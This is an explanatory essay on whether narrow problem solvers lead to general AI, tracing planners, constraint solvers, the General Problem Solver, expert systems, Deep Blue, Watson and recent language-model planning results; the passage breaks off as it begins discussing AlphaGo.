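# Whether specialised solvers for narrow problem classes produce general intelligence

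## What is a specialised solver, and what would count as general?

A specialised solver is a computer program that solves one kind of problem well, such as scheduling exams, proving theorems in geometry or choosing moves in the board game Go. The first researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) wrote programs for chess, checkers and logic. Many of the field's best-known recent successes pair a specialised program with a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers that training fits to examples.

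The field also has a larger ambition, now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is to build a machine that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can. People have long disputed whether the specialised successes lead to AGI. Hector Geffner, who works on automated planning, once contrasted programs that rival the best human experts in their own domains with children, who he said were still better than those programs at solving problems in general. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "solver" and "general".

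### Solvers and learners

*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) divides modern AI programs into learners and solvers. Both turn an input into an output. A learner derives the rule for doing so from data or experience. For example, training on labelled photographs adjusts a neural network until it labels new ones correctly. A solver computes the answer from a formal description of the problem, which Geffner calls a model, without any training. A SAT solver, for instance, takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and reports whether any setting of them makes the formula true. A classical planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

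A problem class consists of all the problems that share one form of description. The AI programs that people wrote by hand in the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen. A solver is general in the sense that it has to deal with every problem that fits its model, a class that Geffner (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called "infinite but perfectly well defined". Geffner's condition is that somebody provides "a suitable representation", which implies that the solver is useless outside its class. A SAT solver, for example, can do nothing with a photograph or a tenancy dispute until somebody turns it into a formula.

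Planning shows how one program can handle a whole class of problems. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of facts in the description, so a planner relies on search, which means trying possible steps in some order until one passes a test. To judge which steps lead towards the goal, the planner first solves a simplified problem in which no action ever undoes anything. A truck that drives from Paris to London is then in both cities at once. This is impossible in reality, but a plan for the simplified problem is quick to find, and its length gives a rough estimate of the distance to the real goal. The planner derives this estimate from the description alone, whatever the description is about.

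Geffner compared solvers with learners using two programs that play Atari video games about equally well. DQN, a neural network that learned the games by trial and error, needs a great deal of training and then plays instantly. The planner IW(1) needs no training but spends about half a second on each move. He concluded that solvers are general in a way that learners cannot be, because a learner needs experience on related problems.

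That conclusion now needs amending. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several language models, without tools, on 360 newly generated planning tasks from eight domains. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training to follow instructions and reason. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 tasks, while the best classical planner, given half an hour per task, solved 234. The much older GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the descriptions with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. Recall probably does not explain much of the result. Gemini's written reasoning often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, but its net loss was seven tasks in those four domains and also seven in the four it never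 identified.

Any plan the planners return is still guaranteed to be valid, whereas Corrêa and colleagues had to check every plan from a language model with a separate program. The planners also typically finished within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips, and the planners keep a clear lead when the task demands the shortest plan. Geffner's sentence can still be defended if read literally, since a language model's training text contains plenty of experience on related problems. But solvers are no longer the only systems that can tackle an unfamiliar formal problem without practising on it first.

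### Four programs

Four programs, each more general than the one before, show where the human work goes.

The simplest example is the Sudoku solver in Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (2006), which is about a page of code. For every empty square, the program keeps a list of the digits that could still go there. When only one digit is left for a square, the program removes that digit from the lists of the 20 other squares that share a row, column or box with it. When only one square in a row, column or box can still take some digit, the program puts the digit there. Each change can trigger others, a process called constraint propagation. Propagation alone solves easy puzzles. On one hard puzzle, it stalled with 61 squares open and more than 10^38 ways to fill them. The program then picked the square with the fewest candidates, tried a digit, propagated the change, and backed up when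 it reached a contradiction. It solved that puzzle after trying only 25 possibilities. On a set of 95 hard puzzles, it averaged 0.04 seconds each.

Norvig's program takes 81 characters as input, one for each square. The rules of Sudoku are built into its code, and it can apply only those rules. *Sudoku-Bench* (2025), a test for language models, collects 100 Sudoku variants whose setters combine rules in new ways or invent rules that only ordinary language can express. One sort of variant requires the player to break all the standard rules. Somebody would have to rewrite Norvig's program before it could solve these variants.

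A constraint solver removes that restriction. In the approach described in *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2007), the user lists variables, the values each may take and the relations that must hold between them, and a general-purpose program finds values that fit. Sudoku becomes 81 variables with the values 1 to 9, and 27 constraints, each requiring the squares in one row, column or box to differ. The same solver will timetable a university's exams if the variables are times and rooms, and the constraints forbid overfull rooms and two exams at once for any student. Propagation works here too, and it doesn't need a grid. If x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2 and must add up to 1, the solver rules out 2 for both before it tries any values.

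The user must now supply the formulation, which is the translation of a situation into a formal problem that the solver accepts. MiniZinc is a widely used language for writing formulations. *Text2Model* (2026) explains that it keeps the model in one file and the data for a particular case in another, so that the first file describes a problem class (such as exam timetabling) and the second a single problem (such as this summer's exams).

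Writing the first file is skilled work. Rossi and colleagues warn that a poor choice of model can make a problem very hard to solve, and that many real problems have constraints that no answer can satisfy together, so somebody must decide which demands are only preferences. The constraint researcher Eugene Freuder had set the field the goal "The user states a problem; the computer solves it". Ten years later, in *Holy Grail Redux* (2007), he found the progress disappointing because most of the research had gone into faster algorithms. The first item on his list of what was missing was a way of acquiring "a complete and correct representation of real problems". *CP-Model-Zoo* (2025) still described writing such models as an art.

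The third program automates part of that art. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model each draft a MiniZinc model from a plain description of a problem. Other copies, without access to the drafts, use the same description to write short programs that check whether an answer meets the stated requirements. A draft that fails to compile, yields no solution or prints its answer in the wrong format goes back for repair. If most of the checking programs reject the answer, the copy that wrote the draft can revise it, or leave it unchanged if it judges the checkers to be wrong. A final group of copies votes on which draft to keep. On 100 problems, the system outperformed earlier methods with each of the five language models tested.

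The remaining errors are in the meaning of the model. The compiler reports syntax errors, and a language model can usually fix them, but nothing reports a missing constraint. If the model omits the rule about students who take both subjects, the solver can return a timetable that satisfies every constraint it was given but schedules those subjects at the same time. Song and Cohen call such errors the primary obstacle. Their checking programs reduce these errors but do not eliminate them, because a misleading sentence in the description can cause mistakes in both the draft and the checks. The user must still decide that the situation is a constraint problem, describe every requirement, and specify the formats for the data and the answer.

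The fourth program is a specification, and whether any existing system meets it depends on the test. It learns a kind of task that neither it nor its makers have prepared for. It might be put to work in an exams office where nobody has written down what makes a good timetable, complaints arrive in June, and two departments have an unspoken arrangement about the large hall. It would have to find out which facts matter, what its actions do and what counts as success. Geffner listed similar open problems in 2018: learning a model from a stream of actions and partial observations, learning which variables to put in it, and dealing with a world "that is not segmented into problems or tasks". People would still supply a purpose, the chance to try things and some reaction to the results, but the program would have to formulate the problem itself.

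The first three programs all propagate constraints and search in much the same way. They differ in who formulates the problem and how much of the formulation a person has to finish before the machine can start.

### A working definition of generality

Generality here means the range of different and unfamiliar problems a system can handle without anyone rebuilding it for them.

The definition makes generality a matter of degree, on which the literature is divided. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues sort systems into narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the binary and propose five levels, the highest being a system that can do every cognitive task humans can. Degrees are more useful for comparing a constraint solver with a Sudoku program, since both are far from the highest level.

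The word "unfamiliar" matters because breadth alone is easy to fake. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on a set of broad abilities, each weighted at 10 per cent, so that brilliance at one cannot make up for the lack of the others. But *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions that count tasks, because a large enough collection of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting one without having the quality it was meant to capture. François Chollet's measure of intelligence addresses the same worry by assessing how well a system acquires new skills.

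The condition "without anyone rebuilding it" takes human help into account, but it requires a definition of rebuilding. A new description in ordinary language should not count, since a human newcomer gets one too. New code should count, and so should training that people arrange for the task or a formulation that an expert writes by hand. By this standard, a constraint solver covers very few problems on its own, though it covers a very wide range when an expert formulates them. Song and Cohen's system is more general than the solver inside it, even though it can't solve anything that the solver couldn't solve if given the right model.

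*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is not truly general, so a definition based on human abilities should not use the word "general". This seems correct as a point about the word, and it weakens any claim that a system is general without qualification. The objection does not rule out comparing the ranges of two systems, because saying that one handles more unfamiliar problems than the other does not require a view about whether people can handle all of them.

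### Joining a learner to a solver

A hybrid system joins a learner to a solver, a search procedure or a verifier, which is a program that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. People combine them because the two sides have different weaknesses. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) surveys more than 50 papers and summarises the usual complaints: learners need huge amounts of data and carry little over to new tasks, while systems that reason with symbols handle noise badly and face too many combinations to search. The complaint about new tasks predates the language models that Corrêa and colleagues tested. A few of the many patterns it catalogues matter most here.

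A solver can combine search with learning. Go has too many possible continuations for any program to try them all, so AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, used neural networks to judge positions and decide where on the board to look. Van Harmelen and ten Teije stress that a classical search used those learned judgements, contrary to the popular belief that AlphaGo was a single learning system. People supplied the rules of the game.

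In other hybrids, the learner runs first and calls a solver. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes two such methods, Faithful CoT and PAL, in which a language model turns a question into a program and a deterministic solver runs it. The methods use programs because ordinary words are ambiguous, so a sound plan written in them can still lead to a wrong answer. Song and Cohen's system is another hybrid of this kind.

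A solver or a verifier can also supply the training signal. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. *Solving Sudoku by Heuristic Search* points out that, for Sudoku on grids of any size, every known method of solution is inefficient, but the time needed to check a completed grid grows only modestly with its size. A verifier can therefore mark millions of a learner's attempts, and reinforcement learning uses those marks to raise the probability of behaviour that earned a reward. A search can also provide the signal. Geffner describes AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as a learner that imitates a planner and improves the planner as it goes.

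This last arrangement, training on a verifier's marks, bears on generality because it changes the learner itself. A language model that calls a solver loses the extra skill when the solver is removed, but a learner trained this way may also improve on problems that the verifier never marked. Researchers call such an improvement transfer, and only experiments can show whether it happens and how far it extends.

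### Three different claims

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, says that hybrids are "inherently more general because they're not tied to one playbook". This is partly right, because a system that can both search precisely and cope with messy data will handle some problems that neither method could handle alone. But his simplest example of a hybrid is AlphaGo, where combining two methods made the system better at Go without widening the class of problems it could solve. Bennett gives the reason a few sentences later when he says that search usually runs on symbols whose meaning depends on human interpretation, and somebody has to decide how to represent the problem in those symbols.

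The claim that specialised solvers "produce general intelligence" may mean that one system, the hybrid itself, is general. The test is to give that system unfamiliar problems and measure how much help it needs. AlphaGo fails this test immediately. A language model with a constraint solver attached does better, but finding out how much of its range comes from the solver requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component.

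Someone else may mean that building such systems brings the field closer to generality. This claim is about research, so it could be true even if every system so far were narrow, provided that the methods remain useful after the programs themselves are abandoned. Geffner defended solver research on these grounds in 2013. He argued that the competition to solve larger and larger problems had filtered out ideas that merely looked good, and that the estimates that guide planners might even shed light on the role of gut feelings in human thought. He contrasted this research with an earlier generation of expert systems, which aimed at expert performance in one domain and, on his account, did not address general intelligence. Testing the claim requires historical evidence about which later, broader systems used what was learned from the narrow ones, and whether those broader systems would have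 been developed anyway.

The phrase can also mean that enough specialised systems would together amount to a general one. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* reports the standard objection that a bundle of narrow skills may still fall short of general intelligence, and that nobody can ever finish the list of skills to include. The four programs suggest a more specific difficulty. Even if a library held a solver for every problem class anyone has described, something would still have to recognise which class a new situation belongs to, write the formulation and notice when no class fits. If a person does this, the collection is only as general as that person. A learner could do it instead, but then much of the generality that the argument credits to the solvers belongs to the learner.

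## Why did the first general problem solvers give way to narrow ones?

The General Problem Solver, the first well-known attempt at a general program, grew out of a specialised one. In 1955, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began work on the Logic Theorist, which proves theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) retells the program's history and describes running the original 1956 code, most likely for the first time on a machine. The program's makers had tested that version by hand, with Simon's wife, children and graduate students acting as the computer's components. A later version produced the first machine proof in August 1956.

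The Logic Theorist works backwards from the statement it has to prove. It first checks whether the statement is a known theorem with other expressions in place of the variables. If that fails, it looks for a known theorem of the form "if p, then q", where q is the statement, and tries to prove p instead. If the statement has the form "if p, then r", it can also find a known theorem "if p, then q" and try to prove "if q, then r". Newell, Shaw and Simon gave it the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and it proved 38. For each theorem it could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove.

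All of the Logic Theorist's methods were specific to logic. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that a theorem prover by Hao Wang soon performed much better even there. Wang argued that programmers should use what logicians already knew. AI researchers replied that they wanted to find out how people would solve such problems. That interest led Newell, Shaw and Simon to look for methods that a person might use on any problem, rather than build a better logic program.

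### How the General Problem Solver worked

Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, after comparing the Logic Theorist's behaviour with transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) write in *In Pursuit of Mind* that the people were more goal-directed than the program, choosing steps that would bring them closer to what they wanted. Newell later called GPS the first program "to have pretensions to generality", because it kept its problem-solving machinery separate from the task description.

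*General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short course page from the University of Texas at Austin, lists the parts of a task description. These include states, operators that change one state into another, a start, and a goal. The description also has a procedure for finding the differences between two states and a "table of connections" listing, for each kind of difference, the operators that may reduce it.

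GPS uses a procedure called means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks the most important difference, looks up an operator for it and tries to apply that operator. If the operator doesn't apply yet, GPS makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and works on it in the same way. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, which calls for a flight. The traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals.

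The missionaries and cannibals puzzle illustrates the method. Three missionaries and three cannibals stand on the left bank of a river with a boat that holds two people. All six must cross, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on any bank that has missionaries on it.

Before GPS could start, a programmer had to turn this story into a formal description. The programmer can describe each state by the number of missionaries on the left bank, the number of cannibals there and the position of the boat. The programmer then writes an operator that moves people across, on the conditions that the boat carries one or two people, that they all come from the bank where the boat is, and that no missionaries are outnumbered by cannibals on either bank afterwards. The differences between a state and the goal are people on the wrong bank and a boat on the wrong bank. The table links both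 differences to the crossing operator, and the programmer ranks the first above the second.

The shortest solutions take 11 crossings. This is one of them, with M for a missionary and C for a cannibal:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the right | 2 C | 3 M, 1 C | 2 C |
| 2, to the left | 1 C | 3 M, 2 C | 1 C |
| 3, to the right | 2 C | 3 M | 3 C |
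| 4, to the left | 1 C | 3 M, 1 C | 2 C |
| 5, to the right | 2 M | 1 M, 1 C | 2 M, 2 C |
| 6, to the left | 1 M, 1 C | 2 M, 2 C | 1 M, 1 C |
| 7, to the right | 2 M | 2 C | 3 M, 1 C |
| 8, to the left | 1 C | 3 C | 3 M |
| 9, to the right | 2 C | 1 C | 3 M, 2 C |
| 10, to the left | 1 C | 2 C | 3 M, 1 C |
| 11, to the right | 2 C | nobody | 3 M, 3 C |

After the first crossing, four people are still on the wrong bank, so the table gives another trip to the right as the next move. That trip is impossible because the boat is already there. Returning the boat becomes a subgoal, and one cannibal rows it back to the left.

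The sixth crossing is the hard one in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Only two people remain on the left bank, but if either a missionary or a cannibal brings the boat back alone, the missionaries are outnumbered on one bank. The only legal crossing that doesn't undo the fifth takes one of each back, which leaves four people on the left again. A program that had to reduce the main difference at every step would be stuck. GPS can make this move because it treats returning the boat as a separate subgoal, and while working on a subgoal it ignores the effect on the larger goal. This could also hurt its performance. Newell and Simon noticed that GPS's subroutines, which had no information about the wider context, would pursue one line deeper and deeper without result.

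Once formalised, the puzzle has only 32 combinations of people and boat, of which 20 are legal and 16 can be reached from the start, so a blind search would also solve it at once. Much of the difficulty for a person lies in seeing that only the two counts and the position of the boat matter, and the programmer has already done that for GPS. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among GPS's weaknesses. They say that deciding which operators and which aspects of a situation to include is a key insight in solving any problem, and that GPS never addressed it.

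One example of how much the choice of representation matters is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit. In the obvious formulation, a state is a partial assignment of digits to letters. The puzzle becomes easier if the state also records the carries between columns and whether each letter's digit is odd or even, but the person who adds those details has already done some of the solving.

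### More tasks, the same power

GPS was meant to work on many different tasks, and Newell's doctoral student George Ernst tested how general it was. Ernst and Newell reported the work at a computing conference in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967) and gave the full account in their book *GPS* (1969). They aimed to make the program more general while holding its power fixed, where power means how well the program copes with hard problems of a given kind.

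The book covers 11 kinds of task. Besides missionaries and cannibals, GPS worked on the Tower of Hanoi, the bridges of Königsberg, a monkey that has to reach bananas, and puzzles about water jugs, coins and a father crossing a river with two sons. It also did some symbolic integration, proved a theorem in predicate logic, parsed sentences and continued series of letters. It mostly worked on a single small exercise of each kind.

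GPS used the same problem-solving method for every task, which was an achievement in the 1960s. But programmers had to supply separate states, operators, differences and a table for each task, and some tasks also required changes to the format used to describe them. In integration, for example, the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so Ernst had to give GPS a way to represent expressions without a fixed order.

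Ernst and Newell concluded that generality and power came into conflict in how problems were represented. The format had to be flexible enough for a programmer to express a new kind of problem, but regular enough for GPS's methods to find the differences between two states and work out what an operator would do. Each extension of the format made those tasks harder, and someone had to extend the methods to match.

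The number of tasks overstates what the General Problem Solver (GPS) could do alone, because experts formulated all 11 task descriptions. Without them, GPS had as little range as a constraint solver without a model. Evidence from one program does not prove that every general system must be weak.

### Small worlds and the combinatorial explosion

Newell, who warns that he was a partisan in some of the disputes he describes, writes that the early programs each took one difficult, well-defined task, such as chess or theorem proving, and showed that a machine could do it. Critics objected that none of them could do the trivial things that people call common sense. From the mid-1960s, many researchers therefore turned to small made-up situations, where they could study everyday reasoning without the distraction of a hard task. In this account, the move to toy problems was not simply a retreat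 from generality. One of these problems, the monkey and the bananas, came from experiments that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had done with a chimpanzee called Sultan.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970, was the most admired of these programs. A user typed English sentences about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. SHRDLU could work out which block "it" referred to, move other blocks out of the way to carry out a command, and answer questions about why it had moved them. Few earlier systems had combined grammar, meaning and planning in one program, as SHRDLU did.

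It could do this because Winograd had given it a complete record of the table, including where each block was, and had defined words as procedures that consulted this record. He had defined nothing outside the table. Adding a second subject would have required new definitions, and most subjects have no complete record to consult. Newell reports that researchers who worked on language in the 1970s found that even the simplest stories required a surprising amount of knowledge and inference.

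Other researchers hoped that logic would supply the general engine. In 1965, Alan Robinson published resolution, a method that lets a program derive conclusions from any collection of statements in a standard logical form. Researchers soon used it to answer questions, plan robots' actions and write programs. Newell recalls that for a time it seemed such engines "would sit at the heart of any general AI system".

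Within a few years, researchers found that the engines could handle only trivial tasks. A resolution program combines statements to get new ones, but it had no good way to select the relevant combinations. With 1,000 statements there are 499,500 pairs to consider, and each new conclusion creates more pairs. Researchers call this runaway growth in the number of possibilities the combinatorial explosion. Newell says that the engine treated all statements alike, whatever they meant, and that nobody could tell it how to approach a particular problem.

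The applied mathematician James Lighthill made combinatorial explosion a central criticism in his 1973 survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that methods which looked impressive on small examples would fail as the amount of knowledge grew, because the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows much faster than the number of pieces. He thought programs had succeeded where people had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one specialised subject. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report.

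Lighthill was right about the programs of his day, but the people who wrote them already knew about the combinatorial explosion. Newell's 1955 design for a chess program relied on rules of thumb because the number of possible continuations was unmanageable. Researchers had not yet found a way to guide the search that worked equally well in every subject. GPS's differences and tables were one attempt, but a person had to write a new table for each new subject.

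### Putting the knowledge in

If general guidance was too weak, the obvious alternative was specific guidance. Edward Feigenbaum, who had studied under Simon and moved to Stanford, argued that a program's power comes from the knowledge it contains about its subject and much less from its method of inference. Programs built on this principle are called expert systems. Their makers interviewed specialists and recorded their answers, usually as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this".

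The first of the narrow solvers was DENDRAL, which began in the late 1960s and worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the masses of its fragments. In the mid-1970s, MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended drugs. Newell judged that several medical programs of this period performed competently on real cases. GPS had never done anything that a customer would pay for, but R1, also known as XCON, configured the computers that the Digital Equipment Corporation sold. Laird and Rosenbloom describe R1 as one of the first AI systems in daily commercial use.

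Newell doubted that knowledge had replaced search. He observed that expert systems repeatedly turned out to use search, and that where they didn't, the problems were very easy given the knowledge people had put in. On his account, an intelligent program needs to search both among the possible steps towards a solution and in its own memory for knowledge about which steps to try. The second search can be fast because somebody has organised the memory for that purpose. Newell's account fits the evidence better than Feigenbaum's slogan does. But it also implies that a program's advantage in a domain comes from the person who filled and organised its memory, and doesn't extend beyond what that person put in.

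An expert system's competence could end abruptly where its rules did. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy said that the medical program MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of cholera long before the treatment ended. MYCIN had rules about organisms and drugs but none about how a disease progresses, and nothing in the program detected that this omission mattered.

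Newell had tried to get rid of such sharp boundaries with MERLIN, a system he worked on with Jim Moore and Richard Young. It was meant to understand new things by analogy with what it already contained, so that its competence would decline gradually instead of stopping abruptly. Laird and Rosenbloom report that the team never made it work well enough to be useful, and that Newell considered it a failure.

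Newell's research on general problem solving supplied much of the technology for the narrow systems. He and Simon had arrived at if-then rules through their studies of human problem solving and their frustration with GPS. Feigenbaum and his colleague Bruce Buchanan heard Newell lecture on these rules in 1967 and adopted them for DENDRAL. In the late 1970s, Newell's group tried to build a large rule-based system that would acquire all its knowledge from instruction, without anyone programming the rules. None of the versions could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size. But the project produced a programming language for rules, which John McDermott, a member of the group, used to write R1. In this period, attempts at generality helped produce specialised programs, which is the reverse of the influence expected by people who think specialised solvers will lead to general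 intelligence.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to apply Feigenbaum's principle to everything at once. The project would write down the common sense that expert systems lacked, such as the facts that people stay dead once they die and that a glass must be upright to hold water. Lenat hoped that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading. His staff entered millions of statements by hand, and Cyc could draw conclusions from them that no expert system could have reached, but it did not become the general learner he had hoped for. A medical program can be useful when its rules cover one group of diseases, but common sense has no such boundary, and it is difficult even to tell how much is missing.

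### Generality by definition

McCarthy made the lack of generality in AI the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture and published a revised text, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, in 1987. He wrote that a small addition to what a program should do often meant rewriting it, starting with the data structures. Another symptom was that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense facts that any program could use. He credited GPS with separating goals and subgoals from the subject matter, but he thought it had failed as a general solver because most problems are not given as expressions to be transformed by fixed rules, and most of the knowledge people use does not fit that form either.

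McCarthy also wrote about the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Someone hearing it for the first time might suggest walking upstream to a bridge, and it takes common sense to see that the puzzle excludes bridges without mentioning them. GPS didn't need this common sense, because the programmer's description contained only two numbers and the position of the boat. McCarthy wanted programs that could start from the story. He proposed writing facts in formal logic, independently of any program that might use them, and developing forms of logic in which a program could assume there is no bridge until someone mentions one.

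Geffner describes an impasse in the 1980s, after which most of the field moved from writing programs for ill-defined problems to developing algorithms for tasks with an exact mathematical definition. This shift produced the solvers described earlier and many of the learning methods behind today's neural networks. Researchers could now specify exactly which problems a program should handle and use competitions to find the fastest methods.

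Like GPS, a modern planner takes states, operators and a goal, and Laird and Rosenbloom note that means-ends analysis became a staple of planning systems through STRIPS. The main difference is that a programmer had to tell GPS which differences mattered and which operators reduced them, while a modern planner derives its guidance from the description of the problem. The user therefore no longer has to supply a table for each new task. Geffner's standard for such solvers is that their performance in any one domain should approach that of a program written specially for it. To the extent that they meet this standard, the conflict that Ernst and Newell found between generality and power becomes less severe.

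The solvers achieved this by leaving out the part of the problem that nobody else had solved. Whoever writes the problem description decides what is relevant and rules out options such as using a bridge. A planner is far more general than MYCIN but much narrower than what McCarthy wanted. The general problem solvers of the 1950s gave way to narrower programs partly because knowledge of one subject was the quickest way to limit the combinatorial explosion, and partly because researchers could measure progress on a problem only after somebody had defined it.

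### Newell's reply

Newell never accepted that the parts should stay separate. Newell (1972) put the objection to his colleagues in psychology by proposing to take one speaker at a symposium, estimate how many more excellent papers that person would write before retiring, and ask whether psychology would then have a science adequate to human beings. He suspected that separate results would not combine on their own, and he called for theories that covered the whole of cognition.

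Newell's answer for AI was Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom from the early 1980s until his death in 1992. Soar is an architecture, a set of mechanisms that stays fixed while the knowledge inside it changes. It treats every task as a search through possible states, as GPS did, and stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules, as the expert systems did. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar registers an impasse and automatically sets up a subgoal to resolve it. It then stores the result as a new rule, so that it can handle similar situations later without searching. Newell and his colleagues called this chunking.

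The Soar architecture addressed two of the complaints about earlier programs. GPS used a single method for everything, whereas the method Soar in effect follows depends on what it knows about the task. If its rules don't cover a situation, Soar can fall back on search, where an expert system would have had no answer.

McDermott challenged the Soar group to try their system on a real task, so they rebuilt part of R1, his program for configuring computers, in Soar. The new version started with general knowledge about configuration, which was slow to use, and chunking converted it into fast, specific rules like those McDermott had written by hand. Laird and Rosenbloom regard this as proof that Soar was a viable basis for expert systems, but they are describing their own work, and the test covered only part of one program in a domain that people had already analysed thoroughly. The result supports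 the claim that a single architecture can combine search, expert knowledge and learning. It is much weaker evidence that such an architecture can handle a new domain without human help, since people still gave Soar its initial knowledge of the task.

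## What carried over from the champion game programs?

In the 1980s, while Allen Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon University was developing one architecture for every task, graduate students there built machines that could only play chess. In 1988, one of these machines, Deep Thought, became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of the team then moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Other champion programs followed in quiz shows, Go and a negotiation game. Very little of Deep Blue was useful outside chess, but some of the methods behind these later programs were.

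### Deep Blue

Like most chess programs, Deep Blue looked at its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers and so on, assuming that each side would choose its best move. It skipped any line that could not affect the choice of move, a technique called alpha-beta search. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 specialised chess chips. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions per second. A three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and followed the most forcing lines further.

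Few lines of play reach the end of the game within 12 moves, so Deep Blue also had to estimate how good each final position was. Its evaluation function added up values for about 8,000 features that the chips could recognise. To evaluate rooks, for example, the chip checked each column for pawns and for enemy pieces guarding the far end. A rook behind its own pawn normally got no credit for an open column, but it got about half the credit if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. This rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

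The team created and tuned most of the features by hand, with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin as consultant and test opponent. Benjamin and other grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function. But the team also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the rematch how much the extra chess knowledge helped.

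According to *Deep Blue*, a page on IBM's website, financial modellers widely applied the machine's architecture, which also inspired advances in data mining and drug development. Those fields probably benefited from the general-purpose computer that controlled the chess chips, not from the 8,000 chess features. The trade magazine IndustryWeek pointed out that IBM had not developed this computer, the RS/6000 SP, to defeat Kasparov, and that similar systems were in use at more than 2,800 sites.

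Search techniques spread from chess to other fields, but Deep Blue had taken many of its techniques from earlier chess programs. Its most direct influence was on other chess programs, whether or not the match was a first step towards general intelligence, as some supposed.

### Watson

IBM's next champion program, Watson, played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants respond to clues on almost any topic and lose money for wrong answers. Watson beat two of the show's champions in January 2011. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, says this took almost four years of intensive work.

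Watson divided the work among many components. Some worked out from the clue what type of answer was needed. Others searched a large store of encyclopaedias, news articles and other texts for candidate answers. Scoring programs then rated each candidate, for instance by checking whether it was the right type of thing, whether the dates fitted, or whether a passage that mentioned it resembled the clue. IBM had trained a statistical model on old clues with known answers, and this model weighted the scores and combined them into a single confidence. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough.

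Watson's weighting made up for unreliable individual components, but it could also produce strange errors. Under the heading "U.S. Cities", one clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson gave Toronto. Headings in old games had often been a poor guide to the type of answer, so Watson had learned to give them little weight.

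Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) had already suggested in *Building Watson* that such technology could support health care professionals, and IBM used the Watson name and some of the methods in cancer care. In 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with IBM on a system to advise cancer doctors. University auditors later found that the centre had spent about 62 million dollars on the project, which ended before doctors used the system on patients. The auditors examined contracts and spending and gave no opinion on the technology.

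Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained another product, Watson for Oncology, to recommend treatments. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to the documents, the doctors had used a small number of invented patients for the training. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

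*Jeopardy!* had supplied thousands of old clues, each with one short, undisputed answer that usually appeared in some text. In cancer care, records are incomplete, experts disagree about treatment, and outcomes may take years to appear. IBM had no comparable set of correct answers from which a program could learn which evidence to trust. IBM also used the Watson name for products that had little in common, so the failures in cancer care are weak evidence about the quiz program's components. Watson's success at the quiz was also weak evidence that it could do other work, because the questions covered a wide range of topics but involved only one kind of task.

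### AlphaGo and guided tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it, which meant a program could acquire Go knowledge only by learning.

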